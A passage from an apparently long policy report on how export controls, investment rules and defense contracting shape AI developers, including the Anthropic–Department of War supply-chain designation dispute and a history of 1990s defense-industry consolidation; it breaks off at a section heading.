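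The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, largely closes that gap. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if they know it will provide significant computing power to a company with a Chinese parent. Data center operators that later take on such customers also need a license. Those already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or face possible restrictions on future supplies. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

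"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what developers use to train frontier models. Operators must add together the computing power of linked data centers that share a workload. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. The rule may therefore lead to more ring-fencing, by cloud companies that want to keep a few Chinese customers from affecting a whole network.

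The same rule adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Manus, as an independent Singaporean company, cannot use the exemption for equipment in Singapore, though it could have if it had remained part of Meta.

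Commerce also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under export controls. Before the rule took effect, a Singapore government spokesperson said that the government did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the measure with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The threat gives Singapore, a popular destination for relocating companies, its own reason to scrutinize them.

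### The 50 percent affiliates rule

The headquarters test covers advanced chips. For most other controlled goods, restrictions depend mainly on whether the buyer is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that generally cannot receive US technology without a license. Historically, a listed company's subsidiary was free to buy unless the department listed it too, so a listed company could keep buying through a new subsidiary.

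On September 30, 2025, the bureau extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50 percent or more. Lowenstein Sandler explains that indirect stakes count and that the shares of several listed owners are added together. Thompson Hine (2025) notes that the bureau modeled this "Affiliates Rule" on the Treasury Department's long-standing approach to financial sanctions, and that the rule also counts owners on a separate list of military end users. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, it does not apply to companies owned by a military end user that the government has not listed by name.

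The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The administration suspended it on November 10, 2025 as part of a trade agreement with China, although the suspension applies to every country. During the suspension, according to Fenwick, the restrictions cover only the listed companies and addresses themselves. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027.

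The rule was paused for a year and then for two more months, which makes it hard for companies to plan. It could return in January or be dropped in another trade agreement. Kharon, which sells data on corporate ownership, has kept updating its guide to the rule. Companies planning a restructuring also have to keep checking the rule, since a structure that is lawful in December may need licenses five weeks later.

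### American money and Chinese military companies

The definitions in the outbound investment program determine whether a relocated developer can raise money from American investors. A company counts as Chinese if it is organized or headquartered in China, has its main place of business there, or if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. Chinese persons include Chinese citizens who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States, wherever they live.

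That last provision weakens the usual relocation plan. If Chinese founders and early Chinese backers own 55 percent of a startup, it still counts as Chinese under the provision even after moving its headquarters to Singapore. To change that, they would have to sell shares or become American residents.

Even then, the rules apply only to investments involving a covered technology. For AI, they ban investment in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological, and in systems meant solely for uses such as military targeting and mass surveillance. Investors must notify the Treasury about some smaller models, starting at 10^23 operations. Benchmark's lawyers could therefore rely on what Manus built, without having to prove which country the company belonged to. A startup that trains its own large model could not make that argument.

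In December 2025 Congress gave the program a firmer legal basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defense authorization. The act extends the program beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and adds high-performance computing and hypersonic weapons to the technologies covered. It also covers companies subject to the direction or control of a country of concern, which could include a company whose Chinese shareholding has fallen below half. The reach of this provision will depend largely on how the Treasury defines control in the regulations, which it has 450 days, until about March 2027, to write.

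The Department of Defense also keeps a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. In January 2025 the list included Tencent, a large investor in technology startups, which denied being a military company. Since June 30, 2026, the department has been barred from contracting with listed companies or entities they control. A developer is not listed just because Tencent owns a tenth of it. But if Tencent controlled the developer, moving the headquarters to London would not restore the developer's access to defense contracts.

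### One ownership chain, four versions

The rules measure ownership differently, so a small sale of shares can change a developer's status under one rule but not another. Suppose a Dutch AI developer's Dutch founders own 30 percent of it and a Singapore holding company owns the other 70 percent. A Chinese electronics company on the Entity List owns 60 percent of the holding company, and American and Singaporean funds own the rest.

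The Affiliates Rule applies to one level of ownership at a time. The listed electronics company owns at least half of the holding company, so its restrictions also apply to the holding company. The holding company owns at least half of the developer, so they apply to the developer too, even though the electronics company's indirect stake is only 42 percent (0.60 × 0.70).

If the electronics company then sells 11 percent of the holding company to a Singaporean fund, its economic interest in the developer falls by less than eight percentage points, to 34.3 percent, but its remaining 49 percent stake in the holding company is too small to pass on any restrictions. The table adds two variations in which other Chinese investors buy from the funds.

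| Who owns the Singapore holding company | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Chip controls | Chinese under the outbound program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company 60%, non-Chinese funds 40% | Developer restricted | License needed | Yes |
| Listed company 49%, non-Chinese funds 51% | Not restricted | Depends on who the ultimate parent is | No |
| Listed company 49%, second listed Chinese company 1%, funds 50% | Developer restricted | Depends on who the ultimate parent is | Yes |
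| Listed company 49%, unlisted Chinese fund 2%, other funds 49% | Not restricted | Depends on who the ultimate parent is | Yes |

In the third version, an unrelated company buys 1 percent, and the restrictions return because the rule adds its stake to the first company's. The developer may not know about a sale two levels above it. In the fourth, the extra Chinese investor is not on any list, so its stake matters to American investors but not to exporters applying the Affiliates Rule.

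The chip controls are harder to apply because the bureau's May 2026 guidance sets no ownership percentage for identifying an ultimate parent. If the electronics company kept 49 percent of the holding company and the right to appoint most of its directors, a careful exporter would still treat the group as Chinese. If the shares were widely spread and independent managers ran the holding company from Singapore, the exporter could reasonably argue that the parent was Singaporean.

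While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the developer in the first version of the chain can buy many controlled goods without the license that its listed owner needs, but it needs a license to buy advanced chips.

### British review of moves within a group

American rules mostly depend on who is at the top of the ownership chain, but under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a change in the middle can be enough to trigger the rules. Buyers must notify the government before they pass 25, 50 or 75 percent of the shares or votes in a company active in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The AI category covers work on identifying or tracking people, objects and events, on advanced robotics and on cyber security. A developer of general-purpose agents could easily fall within it.

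Suppose an American group owns a British AI laboratory through a Delaware company and transfers the shares to its Irish subsidiary for tax reasons. The ultimate owner stays the same, but the Irish company acquires control, so the group must notify the British government and wait up to 30 working days for an initial decision. Without approval, the transfer has no legal effect, and the Irish company risks prosecution or a fine of up to £10 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

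Requiring companies to notify the government of transfers within a corporate group can help protect security, because a new intermediate owner may answer to different courts, owe money to different lenders or be easier to sell later. But most such transfers change nothing that a security official would care about, and companies complained about the paperwork. In July 2025 the British government said it would exempt some internal reorganizations, along with appointments of liquidators. An exemption requires regulations, so a group can rely on one only if the regulations are in force and cover its particular transfer on the day it completes. The government can still examine a transaction that does not require notification.

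### Which moves still change the rules

Reincorporating in another country has the least effect. A company cannot escape the American chip controls or the outbound investment program just by registering elsewhere, and China now asserts authority over companies that its citizens have moved abroad.

Moving the actual headquarters, including the executives, can still change the outcome of the chip test if the new parent company does not itself have a Chinese parent. The benefit has shrunk since November, because a developer in Singapore or Malaysia now needs a license for advanced chips regardless of its history. A founder relocating for access to computing power would do better in a country outside the bureau's list of five, such as Japan or Britain.

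Selling shares has the most predictable effect. Bringing the combined Chinese stake below 50 percent takes a company outside the ownership test of the current outbound program, and bringing listed owners below 50 percent would protect it if the Affiliates Rule returns. But predictable thresholds encourage stakes of 49 percent, sometimes with side agreements that leave control unchanged. The COINS Act's language on direction and control seems to address this, but it also makes the result harder for honest companies to foresee.

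A sale to an American parent changes a developer's regulatory position more than any other single move, because it brings the exemption for chips in the five countries and removes most obstacles to American investment. But it is also the transaction that the home government is most likely to block, as Manus found.

American developers have little to gain from moving abroad. Chips containing US technology remain subject to US controls there, and a foreign parent would put an American developer's classified work under review for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The November rule formally removed a control on exporting certain model weights, but the government had never enforced that control. An American developer can therefore often run its model abroad by sending a copy, without moving its headquarters.

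## Becoming a defense supplier: what the status gives and what it costs

An American developer can also change its legal position without selling shares or moving, by taking on the Department of Defense as a customer. Defense suppliers have exemptions and legal protections that other software companies lack, but the legal texts suggest that a developer would gain little from them, because nearly all cover only the product the government buys. It is reasonable to suspect that some developers want military contracts partly for these benefits, though no public document shows a frontier developer seeking contracts for that reason.

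### Exemptions from AI laws

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not apply to AI systems that a company sells or uses "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. This exemption covers private contractors as well as armies, because it depends only on the system's purpose. According to the act's recitals, the law does apply to systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, and to military systems later used for civilian work, even temporarily.

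Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, adapts one copy to read radar images for the Polish army, and sells the original to European banks. The act does not cover the radar system, but the developer must still meet the act's duties for general-purpose models on the original, even if most of its revenue comes from armies. Those duties include technical documentation and, for the most capable models, assessment of systemic risks.

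California's SB 53 has no exemption for defense contractors and gives way only where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract. A contract that forbade a developer to disclose certain incidents on a military network would prevail on that point, but one that did not mention disclosure would change nothing. Developers may also redact their published safety documents to protect national security if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

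As first passed, Colorado's 2024 AI act exempted work under contracts with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and NASA, unless the system helped decide who got a job or a home. The legislature has since repeatedly moved to postpone or revise the act, so developers cannot count on that exemption.

### Protection from lawsuits

In 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

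- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that officials must be free to trade some safety for combat effectiveness, and that contractors facing lawsuits over those choices would raise their prices or refuse the work.

An AI developer would struggle most with the first condition, because officials do not specify a model's weights and usually buy something close to what the developer sells everyone else. The court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no real interest in which way the helicopters' hatches open, so ordinary state law applies. A developer would have a better argument if the department had set detailed performance requirements, reviewed the test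 results and approved a particular version. Courts have not yet decided how the defense applies to general-purpose models.

Under the third condition, if a developer had warned the department in writing that its model was too unreliable to select targets, the warning would help it in court after a fatal error. Anthropic gave such a warning, and the department treated the company's refusal to drop the matching contract term as a security risk.

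Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, also allows the government to promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks". The contract must define the risk, and an official at the level of a department secretary must approve the promise. The indemnity covers only losses that insurance does not, and generally excludes those caused by willful misconduct by the company's senior managers. Work on rocket propellants easily counts as unusually hazardous. An AI developer would have to persuade the department that a software error does too, which is plausible for a model in a weapon but much less so for one that drafts memos. No AI developer has disclosed an indemnity of this kind.

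A third protection, the SAFETY Act of 2002, can cover commercial sales as well. It limits liability for technologies that the Department of Homeland Security has approved as defenses against terrorism, but only for claims arising from an act of terrorism. A company does not need a defense contract to apply for approval.

| Possible gain | What it covers | Effect on the commercial model |
|---|---|---|
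| EU AI Act exclusion | Systems solely for military, defense or national security use | None |
| SB 53's federal contract clause | Duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | None, unless the contract restricts disclosures about that model |
| Government contractor defense | Designs the government specified or approved | None |
| Indemnity under Public Law 85-804 | Risks defined in the contract | None |
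| SAFETY Act | Approved anti-terrorism technology | Possible, but only for terrorism claims |

### Influence over future rules

Suppliers meet the officials who write the rules, and their executives sometimes take government roles. In June 2025 the Army commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. Suppliers also learn early what the government wants, which helps them design products and lobby for rules they can already satisfy.

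This influence may depend little on being a supplier. Anthropic had lost its standing as a defense contractor, and the department was still excluding it when it signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The company had also been discussing its Mythos model with senior White House officials since April, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws.

### What the buyer can demand

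In a memorandum on AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The clause removes any limits a supplier sets beyond the law. The remaining limits depend partly on rules the department writes for itself. For example, its directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can revise it without asking Congress.

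Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can also place a "rated" order, which a company must generally accept and fill ahead of its other customers' orders. Willful refusal is a crime. The act protects the company from damages if it breaks other contracts to comply, but a developer short of computing power would still have to make customers such as hospitals or banks wait. Staying out of defense work does not avoid this risk, because the government can send a rated order to any American company, but officials are more likely to use the act when they already depend on the product.

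Whether such an order could force a developer to remove its usage limits is untested. Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not offer the item, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer could argue that its usage policy is a term of sale and that a model without limits is a product it does not sell. The government could reply that the developer had already negotiated special terms for the military, or could have Commerce override the exceptions.

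Finally, the department can exclude a supplier. It can decline to buy, and it can suspend or debar a contractor for misconduct after notice and a chance to respond. A supply-chain risk designation is more severe, because it can also stop other contractors from using the supplier's products in their government work. According to Amodei, the government had never applied one to an American company until 2026.

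### Anthropic's two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed record of what happened next. Anthropic had passed more security checks than most software companies face. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work. Claude Gov, the version for security agencies, had a special usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

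That policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the department typed into the model.

In fall 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff AI tools, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Between December and March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, discussed the terms by email and exchanged draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

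Anthropic defended the two limits on different grounds. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that the law had not caught up with surveillance by AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to defense but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. The limit on weapons could therefore lapse as the technology improved, while the limit on surveillance would probably last until Congress changed the law.

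### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to the trial court, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

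Amodei refused publicly on February 26 and called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. The government could not have carried out both for long, but they make more sense as bargaining tactics, because a buyer that depends on one supplier has reason both to secure the product and to fear the supplier.

On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the department to designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, Hegseth's ban would have barred an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude for payroll.

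The department prepared its justification afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the notice on March 4. Michael argued that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto", could disable or alter the model during combat, and had become hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

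On the morning of March 4, a day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

The business effects went beyond the military. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive tried to reassure customers that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of defense contracts.

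### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate case on March 9. One case had to start in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that ruled on TikTok, because Congress gave that court exclusive power to review decisions under the newer law.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Separate act of 2018 |
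| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won, August 27, 2026 | Government won 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked all the measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, like planting malicious code, and saw no connection between those acts and a supplier openly insisting on contract terms.

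The government also changed its account of the danger. In March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and that the department and its contractors tested each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

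Lin also found procedural failures. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. By law, Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. His six identical letters did not discuss any.

On free speech, the government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the record did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk. She ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. Her ruling leaves the department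 free to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit had taken a different view from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war. The court then upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

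The majority relied on the broader wording of the 2018 act. According to Bot Mutiny, it held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and Anthropic shapes what Claude will and will not do each time it trains a new version. Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, but this did not help because the department could not keep using old models "trapped in amber". In *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

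Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. He considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because the department sent its reasons on March 19, let Anthropic respond, and refused to reconsider in June. On speech, he concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

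Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggest deliberate deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026) also criticized the majority's method in the Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

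### How both rulings can stand

The rulings' readings of the statutes are compatible. A company that is not an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system can still be a "person" that might "manipulate" one. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on speech. In the same dispute, one court found direct evidence of retaliation and the other found no causal link. This may be partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business, which were more obviously punitive than the formal exclusion. She also considered evidence from outside the department's official file, including Michael's "very close" email. But these differences don't fully explain the split, because she also found evidence of retaliation in the department's own memo.

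For now, defense contractors cannot use Claude in work that the 2018 act covers, even though Anthropic won in California. Lin's judgment does block Trump's government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, so civilian agencies can buy Claude and defense contractors can use it in their commercial divisions.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all its judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that foreign terrorist organizations receive more procedural protection than it did. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse, also in Lawfare, thought the full court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings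 for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of August, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold at both sides' request until the Washington case was decided. Neither side has announced a settlement.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. The contract extracts it published allow the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said the deal still barred using them for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, because the contract referred to existing laws and policies that restrict such uses. It also said the department would have to follow those rules as they stood at signing, even if they later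 changed. Days later, after criticism from its own staff and others, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a leaked memo that these protections were "safety theater", and later apologized for the memo's tone. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract.

Google reached its own classified agreement in April. According to The Information, a technology news site, it allows "any lawful government purpose". It has language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If that report is right, the limits express a shared intent that Google could hardly enforce. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and xAI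 has published no limits of its own.

Anthropic and OpenAI both formally object to the same two uses. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would bind the department even where the law allowed the use, but OpenAI accepted the department's clause and relied on existing rules, its own safety software and cleared staff. This arrangement gives OpenAI more technical control over its installed models than Anthropic had over Claude. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", that control could count as a supply-chain risk if OpenAI and the department had a dispute.

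### A veto or a stated limit

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint are accountable for military decisions, and a company's executives are not. Soldiers also need to know that their tools will work. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time when it needed an exception to one of the limits. That would not work in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the designation for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

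Anthropic's defenders reply that a limit stated in advance creates very little uncertainty. The department had worked under these two limits for about two years, and could have planned around them or bought another model. The defenders also fear that companies will now hide their doubts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, made a related complaint, warning that the September ruling widens the conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about where they stand.

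The government argued that declining to buy Claude would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach military systems through subcontractors. This is a reasonable concern about weapons and intelligence systems, where the department needs to know what they contain. But the memo justifying the designation did not mention it, and Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules already had ways to deal with subcontractors. The department has a strong case for removing a model from its own systems when it dislikes the terms, but almost none for Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business, which the department's own lawyers declined to defend.

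Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* quotes Michael as saying in May that the department would "never again" depend on a single AI model. Having several suppliers would strengthen the department's bargaining position, because losing one, or dismissing one that objects, would do it less harm.

### Public oversight or buyer control

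The scrutiny that comes with defense work serves the buyer. Clearance vetting does not cover whether a model behaves well. The department tests each model before using it, but does not normally publish the results. Officials can find out much more about a developer's military models than they could before, while the public, state regulators and sometimes the developer itself learn little about how the military uses them.

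The department's internal checks have also been weak. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO reported in October 2026 that the department's Responsible AI Working Council had no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026, when Hegseth demanded that Anthropic trust the department to judge lawful use, the department had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible AI positions.

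Congress learned little from the formal notices about Anthropic because they left out the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. The public knows about the emails, the four-page memo and the shifting explanations mainly because Anthropic refused the department's terms and then sued. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the terms, and nothing comparable has come out about how the military uses their models.

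## What defense industry consolidation did to oversight and competition

The Department of Defense says it will never again depend on a single AI model, but for decades it has bought weapons from fewer and fewer companies. In the early 1990s it encouraged those companies to merge. The defense industry therefore has a long record of what happens when security officials want an industry to restructure.

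### The dinner and the merger wave

Defense spending fell 17 percent under President George H. W. Bush as the Cold War ended, and President Clinton wanted further cuts. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran the defense company Martin Marietta, sat next to Aspin and asked why they were there. Augustine recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that Aspin told him he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it.

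Perry showed his guests a graph indicating that the industry had more companies than the budget could support. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) reports that he predicted some would go out of business and urged them to combine. The department would not choose who merged with whom, but it would reimburse some of the costs. Augustine named the evening the Last Supper.

Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought the defense businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments. The government changed its mind when Lockheed Martin tried to combine with Northrop Grumman. The Justice Department opposed the deal with the Department of Defense's support, and the companies abandoned it in July 1998. Former Defense Secretary William Perry, who had encouraged consolidation, told reporters in 2015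 that it had been unnecessary and undesirable.

### Reimbursing the cost of a merger

Merging two contractors costs money before it saves any, because the new company has to close plants, move equipment and lay off workers. Under "flexibly priced" contracts, the government pays a contractor according to its allowable costs. The Defense Department had always paid its share of restructuring costs under these contracts when a company reorganized internally, but it refused to pay them when a merger transferred the contract to a new owner. Officials reasoned that a contract should not become more expensive just because it changed hands.

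On July 21, 1993, the department reversed that practice for mergers it expected to reduce its overall costs. Critics called the new policy "payoffs for layoffs", and in 1994 Congress added safeguards. A contractor could start billing only after it submitted a proposal with projected costs and savings, government auditors checked the proposal, and a senior official certified that the savings should exceed the costs. Billing was usually spread over five years. For mergers after September 1996, Congress required projected savings of at least twice the costs, unless the merger preserved a critical capability and still saved more than it cost.

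The change in policy was worth less to contractors than its reputation suggests. David Cooper, a GAO official, told a Senate subcommittee that the department had paid $179.2 million in restructuring costs by September 1996, but that only about $18 million of that resulted from the new policy (Cooper 1997, *Defense Industry Restructuring*). The department would have paid the rest anyway. Of the $849 million that five merged companies had spent on restructuring, only about $89 million went to benefits and services for laid-off workers, mostly severance pay, while more than half went to disposing of or moving facilities and equipment.

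### What the auditors could confirm

GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) covers seven mergers and acquisitions. The Department of Defense expected them to save it a net $3.3 billion between 1993 and 2000, and estimated that it had already saved $2.1 billion. Lockheed Martin accounted for about 70 percent of the expected total, so the case for the policy depended heavily on one merger.

The Defense Department certified less than 15 percent of the savings first presented by the parent companies of United Defense, a maker of armored vehicles. It certified less than half the savings Lockheed Martin first proposed, mainly because it refused to count any beyond five years.

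GAO also doubted that the mergers had caused all of the certified savings. Lockheed Martin attributed the loss of 1,153 support jobs at its missiles and space business in 1995 to the merger, but Lockheed had forecast 849 job cuts there before it merged. Attributing all the losses to the merger may have overstated that year's savings by $170 million. The merger's expected savings were so large that an overstatement of that size would not have changed the department's decision to pay.

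Lower costs for a contractor do not automatically mean lower prices for the buyer, and GAO concluded that nobody could reliably trace restructuring savings into contract prices. Martin Marietta gave GAO an example from its purchase of General Electric's aerospace business. The Navy paid $1,270,524 each for 25 pieces of test equipment before the purchase and $1,246,230 each for another 25 afterwards. Neither GAO nor the company could tell how much of this reduction of about 2 percent came from restructuring and how much came from workers getting faster at building the equipment the second time.

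The delay in passing on savings was easier to fix. Contractors took an average of 21 months after announcing a merger to include the savings in the rates they used to price new work. Meanwhile, the department awarded them more than 600 fixed-price contracts or modifications worth about $3.9 billion. A "reopener" clause would have let it reclaim its share of the savings later. One such clause recovered $1.8 million on a $48.5 million howitzer contract, but contracting officers rarely used them. GAO wanted to make the clauses mandatory unless an officer explained the omission in writing, but the department agreed only to make officers consider them.

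Even the word "savings" was generous, because the Defense Department's own definitions, as GAO pointed out in 1997, distinguish savings from cost avoidance. Savings free money in an approved budget, while cost avoidance does not reduce the budget because the avoided costs were never in it.

Together, the audits support the claim that mergers cut operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but they do not show that the government received its fair share of the savings. GAO never tried to measure what the loss of competitors might cost later.

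### From 51 companies to five

The best-known figure about the consolidation is that 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors became five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. It appears in the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), which also counts the American suppliers of major weapons:

| Weapons category | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
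|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Defense Department's often-cited figure that 51 prime contractors consolidated into five comes from a federal commission's 2002 report on the aerospace industry, so it describes the mergers of the 1990s. GAO repeated it in October 2023, and no newer official count appears to have replaced it. The figure does not mean that five companies do all the work, since the five largest contractors received 31.3 percent of defense contract spending in 2000, up from 21.7 percent in 1990.

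Some entries in the table are doubtful too. It names Boeing and Lockheed Martin as the two launch suppliers, although they had combined their launch businesses in 2006, and it leaves out SpaceX, which was already launching military satellites and has since merged with xAI. It lists Hughes as a satellite maker, but Boeing bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000. It lists General Dynamics as the only maker of tracked combat vehicles, although BAE Systems' American subsidiary builds the Bradley under a FOCI agreement. The overall decline is real, but the table is not accurate enough to distinguish two suppliers from three.

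By 1998, missile makers and aircraft makers had already merged down to three each, but the number of shipbuilders and vehicle makers kept falling long after officials had stopped encouraging mergers.

### How much the policy caused

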